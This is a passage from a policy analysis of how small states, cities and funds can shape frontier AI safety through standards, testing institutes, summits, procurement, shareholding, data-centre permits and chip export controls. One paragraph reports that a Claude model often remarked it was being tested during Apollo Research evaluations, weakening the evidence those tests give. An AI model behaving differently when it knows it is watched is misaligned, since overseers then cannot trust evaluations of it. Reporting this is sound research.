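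A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about JTC 21's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European standards are also very late. CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver them by April 2025, and a paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the revised deadline. Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who has edited several SC 42 documents, attributes the delay partly to the standards bodies' limited resources and to AI Act requirements that no existing international work covered. The European Parliament's research service reported that the committee had finished one standard by October 2026 and was still developing the rest. By then, partly because the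 standards were missing, the EU had postponed its already enacted rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Attempts to speed up the work have made early involvement even more important. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry vote is positive, the committee can skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version, so a country that waits for the public enquiry may have no effect on the first edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

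### Standards for severe risks

Published standards contain very little about the dangers that frontier laws address. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, but it does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or when to withhold a model. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025, but the certificate, like an Illinois audit, does not show that a model is safe to release.

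SC 42's other projects deal mainly with subjects such as terminology, data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks. The closest to a frontier risk is a project on controllability, or people's ability to intervene in an automated system, which SC 42 put to a vote of its members in 2021. No project in the committee's published record up to 2023 has a title about biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

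Europe also lacks standards for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested them by October 2026. Its one finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. The Commission instead points developers of general-purpose models to the Code of Practice, although following the code does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that a cited standard would.

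Supporters can reply that this is the best time to start, because there is no existing text to replace. That argument is consistent with Büthe and Mattli's findings and with the rule that lets a proposer supply the first draft. The argument is weaker for methods that change quickly. A detailed test of hacking ability could be out of date long before a three-year project ends, and the people who know most about such tests work for developers and a few public institutes.

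Standards are more promising for subjects that change more slowly. Experts could agree on what a developer must disclose about the conditions of a test, how to format an incident report, or what evidence an auditor should examine. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028 but does not specify an audit method in much detail. If SC 42 accepted a project on auditing safety frameworks in January 2027, the normal time limit for completing the standard would be January 2030, so the first audits would take place without it. The committee could publish a technical specification sooner, an intermediate document that it can later turn into a full standard.

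A small state could lead the work on a technical standard with a few allies, but a jurisdiction with a larger market would have to give the standard legal force. New York may be the easiest place to begin, because the office that administers its frontier AI law could probably refer to a standard in its rules.

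## The case for research hubs, testing institutes and hosting talks

An international standard can take three years to write and must pass several votes. A government that pays for research, runs a testing institute or hosts a meeting can act sooner and on its own. Supporters argue that whoever supplies the science and the meeting place shapes what others regard as good practice. Regulators and developers need ways to test models, and most would rather use a good existing method than invent one.

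The state frontier laws leave room for methods developed elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices" as well as formal standards. No official body decides which practices qualify, so a test that several governments and companies already use has a good claim to count as one.

### How a test can become an obligation

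Research usually becomes a norm in three steps. Researchers develop a test method or define a category of risk, public evaluators adopt it, and a legislature or company then writes it into law or policy. Cybench, a test of hacking ability, has gone almost the whole way:

1. **Research.** Researchers at Stanford published Cybench in August 2024. It consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system.
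2. **Public evaluators.** The American and British government institutes used it in late 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran it in a joint exercise.
3. **Company policy.** In August 2025 xAI named Cybench in its safety framework as one of its tests.
4. **Law.** No state frontier law mentions Cybench. But California can fine a large developer that promises in its framework to run Cybench and then does not.

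Cybench's influence goes no further than that indirect obligation. It was also developed in California, although a university in a much smaller place could have assembled the same tasks, since they came from existing competitions. Cybench also became outdated quickly. By 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all of it, so a new model's score is now little help in judging how dangerous the model is.

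### The international testing network

A network of government testing institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

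The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or email. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks, and six countries translated them and checked the results. The two models, each in its best language, acted safely in about 57% and 35% of cases. The best scores in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation were around 99%, but the models and topics differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

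The exercise also tested the common shortcut of having one AI model grade another's behaviour. The two grading models disagreed with human checkers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. A developer that relies on automatic grading alone may therefore overstate how safe its agents are.

Britain led the cybersecurity part, which used Cybench and one other public test on two open models. The institutes varied the settings to see how much the results changed. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. Doubling the text that a model could process and write per attempt made almost no difference, but UK AISI warned that too low a limit could hide a stronger model's abilities. Under many safety frameworks, test results determine whether a developer must add safeguards,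 so the people who choose the test settings can affect that decision without changing the framework.

The network then began to write down its findings. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes later each published an essay on one of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul that summer and marked the completion of their first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

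Singapore can claim some credit for the point about languages because it had led or helped to lead two exercises on the subject, though Japan, Kenya and South Korea shared that interest. Its influence can be traced only as far as the second step, since the guidance is voluntary and none of the three state frontier laws mentions it.

Much of the influence inside the network also comes from the United States. The guidance builds on existing publications, most notably one by the US standards agency, NIST. In February NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of its own AI centre, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Smaller members see the American position early and have a chance to amend it. They also work alongside the EU's AI Office, a regulator with real powers. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes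 to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

### Singapore's research agenda and Montreal's scientists

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts these priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It bases its case for cooperation on what it calls areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. AI developers could likewise share methods for measuring risk, or the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable,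 without losing much commercial advantage.

A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

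Singapore's main achievement is the range of people who took part. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Beijing and Shanghai, but nobody from a large Chinese technology company. The 2026 contributors also included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Few other places could have brought these companies together to agree on a text about safety.

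They agreed on something less demanding. Contributors to the 2025 document spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the 2026 edition describes itself as "not a policy document". Only one of the eight experts who planned the first edition worked in Singapore, so the host probably had more influence over the guest list than over the science. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before better research will help. They say spending on AI capabilities still outpaces spending on safety.

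Montreal supplied much of the science that Singapore used. Yoshua Bengio founded the city's AI institute, Mila, which the Quebec and Canadian governments have both funded. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Song and colleagues built their agenda on that report, and two of the eight planners came from Mila. But Britain commissioned the report after its 2023 summit and provides the secretariat, so Montreal's part in it depends heavily on Bengio's reputation.

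The International AI Safety Report may also have affected European rules. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control over a model. The report has covered that risk since its interim version, and Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the code. But the AI Act's preamble, which negotiators had settled before the interim version came out, already mentioned problems of control. Montreal's scientists probably helped to keep the category in the code and to define it, but they did not introduce it to European law.

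### Laboratories in Zurich and a summit in Geneva

Zurich has one of Google's largest research sites outside the United States, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both opened offices there. Companies are drawn mainly by the city's skilled people. RSIS says that links between policymakers, large companies and universities such as ETH Zurich have given Switzerland a strong lead in fundamental AI research.

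These laboratories give Swiss officials people to consult and sometimes hire, but little control over frontier models, because the companies' leaders decide on training and release in California. A company can also shrink a foreign laboratory more easily than it can move its headquarters. OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024, when it hired three researchers from Google DeepMind, and all three left for Meta the following June. The researchers' skills put them in a strong position with each company, but did not give the Swiss government a say in what the companies did.

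Switzerland will have a more direct opportunity on 21 and 22 June 2027, when Geneva hosts the fifth global AI summit. President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

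A summit host chooses the theme, invites the guests and leads the drafting of the final text. It can also set a deadline, which may be its most useful power. At the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The timing is fairly good evidence that the summits changed what the slower companies did (the fourth level of influence), although they would have felt some pressure from the earlier frameworks anyway.

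The next host can quickly change course, as France did at the Paris summit. It gave more attention to investment and uses of AI than to severe risks, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Switzerland's announced aims are broad. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the minister Albert Rösti wants the Geneva summit to address access to AI for everyone, including developing countries, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use. These aims include no specific requests of frontier developers. New company promises, due by the 2028 summit, would follow the part of the Seoul summit that worked.

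### Where the leading researchers work

Advocates of a larger role for countries other than the United States and China often point to those countries' talent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, one of these countries. It argues that a joint frontier laboratory could "call home" many of them. The same figure appears in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website that carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' own.

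Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people who label their Google Scholar profile "machine learning" and counted 87 who either work outside the United States and China or originally came from elsewhere. The 87 include a Parisian at OpenAI in San Francisco and an American at the University of Toronto. The total doesn't show how many of these researchers work outside the two countries, which could be 60 or only ten. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours people who did influential work years ago over those who train today's models.

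A UN industrial development office in China and the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data compiled another top 100. Peng reports in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field's global top* that half of the people on it work in China and another ten are of Chinese origin and work in the United States. If nearly all of those working in China also come from there, at most about 40 of the 100 could meet the test that produced the figure of 87.

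Where researchers work matters more for influence than where they were born, and the available evidence favours the United States. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In September 2022, 87% of that group were still at an American institution, so foreign origin had not led many of them to leave. The most widely cited researchers were also disproportionately likely to work for companies. The data are four years old and do not show how researchers would respond to a serious offer from home.

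Small states can more realistically recruit the staff for a testing institute than for a frontier laboratory. A frontier laboratory needs hundreds of specialists and enormous amounts of computing power, whereas a testing institute can do useful work with a few dozen people, about as many as the EU's evaluation unit has. Persuading ten experienced researchers to come home and test models would noticeably strengthen an institute in Singapore or Switzerland.

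### Brokers between the United States and China

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a broader theory of how countries between the two powers gain influence. Tran calls them "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and ties to both sides but cannot impose rules on either.

The argument starts from the fact that even a developer cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep what they do know secret. Trust therefore has to come from procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's models or promises. A third country with respected institutions can do the checking and certifying, or translate between the two systems, and both sides have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

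Tran finds three versions of this strategy:

- **South Korea delays and hedges.** It sold more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally, and it obtained waivers from US export controls for its factories in China.
- **Singapore aligns selectively.** It works with each power on particular subjects, such as AI governance or cybersecurity, without joining either camp. Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, notes that Google and Meta run research centres there alongside Alibaba and Huawei.
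- **India reframes the debate.** As chair of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

The theory explains why both powers tolerate, and sometimes welcome, a country in the middle. Its evidence for influence over frontier AI is weaker. South Korea's waivers protected its own factories, and Tran notes that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was considering revoking them. India's language appeared in later international texts, which is the second level of influence. For Singapore, Tran cites its leading role in international forums and the industry groups that adopted its voluntary governance framework, but no rule that Washington or Beijing changed as a result. Tran acknowledges that the paper covers only three countries, does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage, and does not offer a full causal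 theory.

The Singapore Consensus is probably a better example of brokerage than any of these, because people from rival companies in both countries worked on one text. But they agreed on research topics, and nobody asked Singapore to check whether either side was keeping a promise.

Sweden once came closer to that role. In 1976 it proposed that the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests from tremors in the ground. A Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group from 1982, and it ran three large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. The monitoring system in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty grew out of this work. The treaty has not come into force, but its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

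AI may eventually need something similar. Bengio and colleagues' priorities include hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing trade secrets, and a neutral country could help develop and test it. But while Swedish scientists could record a Soviet explosion from Sweden, a testing institute can examine a closed model only if the developer lets it.

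### Access depends on the developer

How much an institute needs a developer's consent depends on the test. It can examine an open-weight model without permission. It can test a released closed model as a paying customer, although the company can suspend its account. It needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release, switch off its safeguards or examine its internal workings. For example, institutes could not test Anthropic's Mythos without an invitation while the company withheld it from general release. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the Singaporean and Canadian institutes have no legal power to demand access.

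Tests by outside evaluators are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe how a Claude model often remarked that it was being tested when Apollo Research evaluated it. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. To address this, evaluators need to see more of a model's reasoning and internal workings, which makes them more dependent on the developer.

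Relying on developers for access may affect what institutes choose to study. A developer is likely to cooperate on methods it would share with competitors anyway, and less likely to help with a test that could delay a profitable release. An institute that expects to ask for access again also has a reason to be tactful about its findings. The joint exercise on agents did not name the models it tested. That was reasonable for a study of methods, but it meant customers could not use the results to choose a safer product.

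Developers do get something in return for working with a small institute. They sell their models in dozens of languages and may lack the staff to test safeguards in Kiswahili or Telugu, both of which the 2025 exercise covered. They would also rather face one agreed method than a different one in each country. But these incentives are weak for a company that already has agreements with the American and British institutes.

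A small institute can avoid part of the problem by developing its methods on open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues place 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It could then offer the finished tests to the EU's AI Office, which could run them on closed models.

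## The case for purchasing, investment and control of inputs

A testing institute in Singapore has to ask a developer for access, and the developer can refuse. But governments are also customers, shareholders, landlords and suppliers, and in those roles they can refuse to deal with a developer. For example, a city with no power over how OpenAI trains a model can still decline to buy it. Supporters of this approach want governments to use these relationships to obtain safety terms that they could not put into law.

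### Why courts give a government buyer more room

American courts distinguish between a state that regulates a market and one that trades in it. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from its state-owned plant for its residents during a shortage, because a private owner could have chosen its customers the same way. In 1993 the court let a Massachusetts water authority require contractors on the Boston Harbor clean-up to accept a labour agreement. Federal law generally keeps states out of labour relations, but the authority was managing its own project, as a private developer might.

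This leniency has limits. In 1986 the court struck down Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years, because the ban punished conduct unrelated to the state's purchases. Massachusetts's Burma law later failed for a related reason. In 1984 four justices concluded that Alaska, as a seller of timber, could not dictate where buyers processed it.

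A contract clause that covers only the model a state is buying is therefore much safer in court than a refusal to deal with any developer whose other models are untested. The narrower clause may be enough, because a developer usually sells the same model to everyone. Sovereign states face no such rule at home, but Singapore, Switzerland, Norway and Canada belong to a World Trade Organization agreement on government purchasing, which limits how far they can favour domestic suppliers in large contracts.

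Purchasing terms can also take effect quickly. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argued that nobody could expect to win a constitutional case against California's 2026 purchasing order before its 120-day deadline. Contracts then fix the terms for years, and some last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. That helps a government that chose good terms, but a contract signed in 2026 may not cover a danger that appears in 2028.

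### What governments write into AI contracts

Companies bidding for California state contracts must disclose any generative AI they would use. The state can then add special clauses or reject a bid that presents "an unacceptable level of risk", according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025). The clauses are compulsory when the state assesses the risk as moderate or high, and departments need approval to change them, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

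The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) contains the clauses. A contractor must give the state reasonable access to security logs, keep prompts confidential, and put a digital watermark on AI-generated material that significantly affects the work. It must also track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the system's training data and output. The state can audit the quality of the training data at any time, with reasonable notice, and ask for the data itself. Read literally, these terms would give a state department access to material that frontier developers guard closely. The clauses do not mention dangerous capabilities, testing before release or the theft of model weights.

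In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". Companies would explain their safeguards to protect public safety and prevent misuse. The order lists three harms as examples: illegal content such as sexual imagery of children, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights. The list is open-ended, so officials could add biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the order does not direct them to. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), describes the order as putting safeguards into contracts instead of imposing general legal duties.

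California struck its largest publicised deal with a frontier developer before those recommendations were due. On 29 June it announced that state agencies, cities and counties could buy Anthropic's Claude at half price per user, with free training and technical help. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions no safety terms. California used its bargaining power to get a lower price, which leaves it in a weaker position to ask for extra testing.

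When Newsom did turn to severe risks that autumn, he chose legislation. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, the State of California sought possible changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent verifiers based inside developers' laboratories. The same document describes the March purchasing order as protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The resulting recommendations, published in November, include compulsory safety standards, outside testing during training and before release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These measures would apply to developers whether or not they sold to California.

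### Cities that buy together

San José started the GovAI Coalition after companies hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data. Staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By 2026 the coalition had more than 600 public bodies as members.

The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes its two main purchasing documents. The Vendor Agreement is a standard addition to a contract, with ten binding provisions on subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Suppliers use the AI FactSheet to provide what the coalition calls the "nutrition facts" of a system, such as its purpose and training data. A shared form saves a small town from writing its own, and a supplier can prepare one set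 of answers for hundreds of customers.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the FactSheet works, using interviews with 19 people at suppliers and public agencies and 39 completed sheets submitted by October 2025. Agencies wanted the sheets for checking risks, but suppliers often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer needed. The coalition mainly checked whether the forms were complete and left each city to judge the quality of the answers. It had hoped to have 200 sheets by March 2025, and it fell far short if the 39 were most of those in existence.

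None of the suppliers in those interviews had more than 200 employees. Many cities buy AI from small companies like these, which build a permit assistant or a translation service on another company's model. Such a supplier can describe its own product but probably does not know whether the underlying model gives dangerous help with biology. To find out, a city would have to get its questions to the frontier developer, and a ten-person supplier has little power to pass them on.

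### Estonia and the European model clauses

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, agreed in 2025 to provide a version of ChatGPT to its upper secondary schools. OpenAI later adapted the Estonian service so that it answers pupils with questions instead of finished solutions. A small state thus changed a developer's conduct by being its customer. But the change required little of OpenAI, which could make it in Estonia alone. The publicly known terms covered learning and pupils' data, not how the model could help someone planning an attack.

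Estonian agencies can also use contract clauses that the EU publishes for public buyers. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) require a supplier to set up a system for identifying and evaluating risks before it delivers a high-risk product. The clauses are based on terms that Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms, so a city's contract became a European template (the second level of influence). They are voluntary and cover particular uses of AI, such as deciding who receives a benefit. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the March 2025 update "really minor" and said that the accompanying commentary did little to explain how to apply the clauses.

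None of the purchasing terms described here from California, the GovAI Coalition or the EU makes a sale depend on tests for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Using government purchasing to make frontier AI safer is therefore largely untried.

### What one customer is worth

California has not published the total cost of its Anthropic deal. A generous estimate is $60 million a year, which assumes that 250,000 state employees each have an account costing $20 a month after the discount. That would have been about 0.3% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which was more than $20 billion. The same calculation for Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officers gives $36 million, or less than 0.2%. These shares would be lower now because developers' revenues have grown.

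The Bloomberg Government article describes California as a market that suppliers cannot abandon. That may be true of the state's consumers and businesses, but a purchasing rule puts only the government's own contracts at stake. Even so, $60 million is 60 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's frontier law, so a large developer might care more about keeping the state as a customer than about avoiding the fine.

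A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic suggests that even a very large buyer has limited influence over a developer. The department wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut it out of some military contracts, Newsday reported. A judge temporarily blocked the label. Anthropic's existing agreement with the department had been worth up to $200 million. A company that refused the Defense Department is unlikely to delay a model at the request of California's state government.

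California's March order responded to the dispute. The state's chief information security officer now reviews new federal labels of this kind, and departments can keep buying from a company if the officer finds the label improper. The order offered some protection to a developer that had kept its own limits on use, which relates more directly to frontier safety than any of the contract clauses do. However, Californian contracts could replace only a small part of the lost business.

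A buyer this size should probably ask for terms that place little burden on the developer. For example, a contract could require the developer to warn the state within 72 hours of a serious safety incident, and let the state cancel without a penalty if the developer broke its published safety framework. From January 2027, developers will already have to send such reports to New York and Illinois, so copying one to Oslo or Singapore would take almost no extra work. The foreign buyer would gain a right to information that it has no law to demand. A government also bargains better if it can switch suppliers, which is why Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises governments that want to avoid depending on one company to require compatible systems when they buy AI.

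### Public funds as shareholders

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil revenue and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Its holdings include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. In 2023 the fund published its expectations on responsible AI. It wanted boards to understand and oversee the technology, and companies to manage its risks to people and society and explain how they use it. Norway has 5.6 million people, and few governments of that size can meet the chairs of so many technology companies.

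The fund also votes at shareholder meetings. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, it supported an American trade union federation's proposal for a report on how Apple used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal received about 37.5% of the votes, a strong result given the board's opposition, but it failed and would not have been binding if it had passed. Such proposals have worse prospects at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could defeat a proposal for stricter model testing even if every outside shareholder supported it.

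Norway's other option is to sell the shares, which it has found hard. In November 2025 its parliament suspended ethical exclusions from the fund while the government reviewed the rules. The finance ministry feared that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, which account for much of its returns. If Norway sold, other investors would buy the shares, and the developer would lose no money directly.

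Investors have more bargaining power when a private company is raising money, because they can negotiate for information or a board seat before they pay. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Neither fund has announced a safety condition on its investments. Anthropic had plenty of willing investors, so it could probably have replaced a fund that insisted on one.

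Public pension funds also face a legal limit. Californian law requires the trustees of CalPERS, the pension fund for the state's public employees, to act for its members, so the governor cannot simply tell them to vote the fund's shares for AI safety. Trustees could still argue that a catastrophe caused by one company would damage the fund's other investments. This gives an investor with shares in thousands of companies a financial reason to want careful developers, though one that is hard to quantify.

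Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 makes this route easier. Norway's fund may buy shares only in companies that are listed or about to be. It can now own part of Anthropic directly, instead of only through shareholders such as Amazon and Alphabet. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported, so a 1% stake would have cost about $17.5 billion. Anthropic must now regularly report its finances and main business risks, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements, including statements about safety.

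A new shareholder still has to wait to put a proposal to a vote. Under the federal rule in force at the start of 2026, someone with $25,000 of shares had to hold them for a year, so a person who bought on the first day of trading could not have filed before November 2027. Before the listing, Anthropic also had an independent trust that could elect most of its board, meant to protect the company's public mission from investors. A trust with that power limits shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster growth.

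### Land, water and electricity

Developers need enormous data centres, which need planning permission and electricity. By the spring of 2026, lawmakers in about a dozen US states had proposed pausing construction. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In January, Madison, Wisconsin, had paused approvals of large data centres for up to a year. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity to be able to cut their demand when the grid is close to failing.

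The demands in these measures included protection from higher electricity bills, limits on water use and noise, and time to write planning rules. None made permission depend on how a company tests its models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the best-known proposal to link the two, a national bill to pause new AI data centres until Congress had adopted safeguards for the technology.

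These disputes are usually narrow. In Memphis, Tennessee, where the frontier developer xAI trains its Grok models, the dispute was over gas turbines that powered the site. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them. The department regulated air pollution and had no authority over whether Grok could help someone make a weapon. A permit condition about that would have been hard to defend in court as a rule about turbines.

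Small states have more freedom to choose. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their use of land and electricity. It resumed in 2022 with a competition in which companies had to show that their designs were efficient and would benefit the economy. In 2023 it chose four proposals, including one from Microsoft and one from a group that included ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A government could make safety a criterion in such a competition, for example by favouring companies that let its testing institute examine their models before release.

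However, a company does not have to build in Singapore. It can train a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi and serve Singaporean customers from there with a short delay. Many data centres also rent space to several companies, so the owner applying for a permit may not control any model. Control over land and electricity gives a government a strong bargaining position only when good sites are scarce everywhere, or when a company has already spent billions on one.

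### The Dutch chip-making machines

Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. These extreme ultraviolet lithography systems use light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make chips for companies such as Nvidia, and developers train frontier models on those chips. Chatham House calls ASML's position "a geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands.

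The Dutch government decides which machines need an export licence. EU law lets a member state control additional products for reasons of public security, so The Hague does not need a vote in Brussels. In practice, it has made the main decisions under pressure from the United States:

1. In 2018 the Netherlands licensed the sale of one extreme ultraviolet machine to China. American officials objected, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse without a delivery.
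2. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023.
3. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines. A year later it extended the requirement to two more models, which Washington had already restricted.

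The United States had leverage in these talks because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources developed in San Diego. The United States claims legal control over some foreign products that rely on such technology. The Netherlands could therefore struggle to use the machines against American wishes, even though a Dutch company makes them.

The Netherlands would also risk heavy lost sales and retaliation if it acted alone. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips with its head office in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe and elsewhere ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its intervention within weeks. Restricting sales to Taiwan or the United States would hurt ASML's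 largest customers and bring a response from the United States, the Netherlands' main military ally.

Chip machines are also several steps removed from a developer's safety practices. Suppose the Dutch government wanted every frontier developer to accept outside tests. ASML would have to impose that condition on TSMC, TSMC on Nvidia, Nvidia on a cloud company such as Microsoft, and Microsoft on OpenAI. If TSMC refused, it could keep using the machines it already owns, at least until they needed parts or repairs. The existing controls avoid this problem because they aim only to keep the most advanced equipment out of one country.

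Even supporters of the strategy tend to seek something other than safety. Chatham House suggests that governments with a specialised capability should trade it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. A country has only so much to trade, and its businesses benefit more from access to models than from better safety testing of models in California.

### Which lever to use

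The ranking below assumes that a government acts alone. The lever that could harm developers most is also the hardest to connect to safety.

| Lever | Strength | Aim at safety | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | 1st | 4th | No substitute exists, but the maker is several contracts away from any developer |
| Land and electricity | 2nd | 3rd | A refusal can delay an expensive site, but permits concern buildings and pollution |
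| Purchasing | 3rd | 1st | A contract can name the model and the test, but one customer is a tiny share of sales |
| Shareholding | 4th | 2nd | A proposal can ask directly about safety, but most votes are advisory and some founders control the result |

It is debatable which of the two middle levers is stronger. A small town with a half-built data centre may have more influence over a developer than Singapore's whole civil service has as a customer, but a town has almost none while a company is still considering whether to build there.

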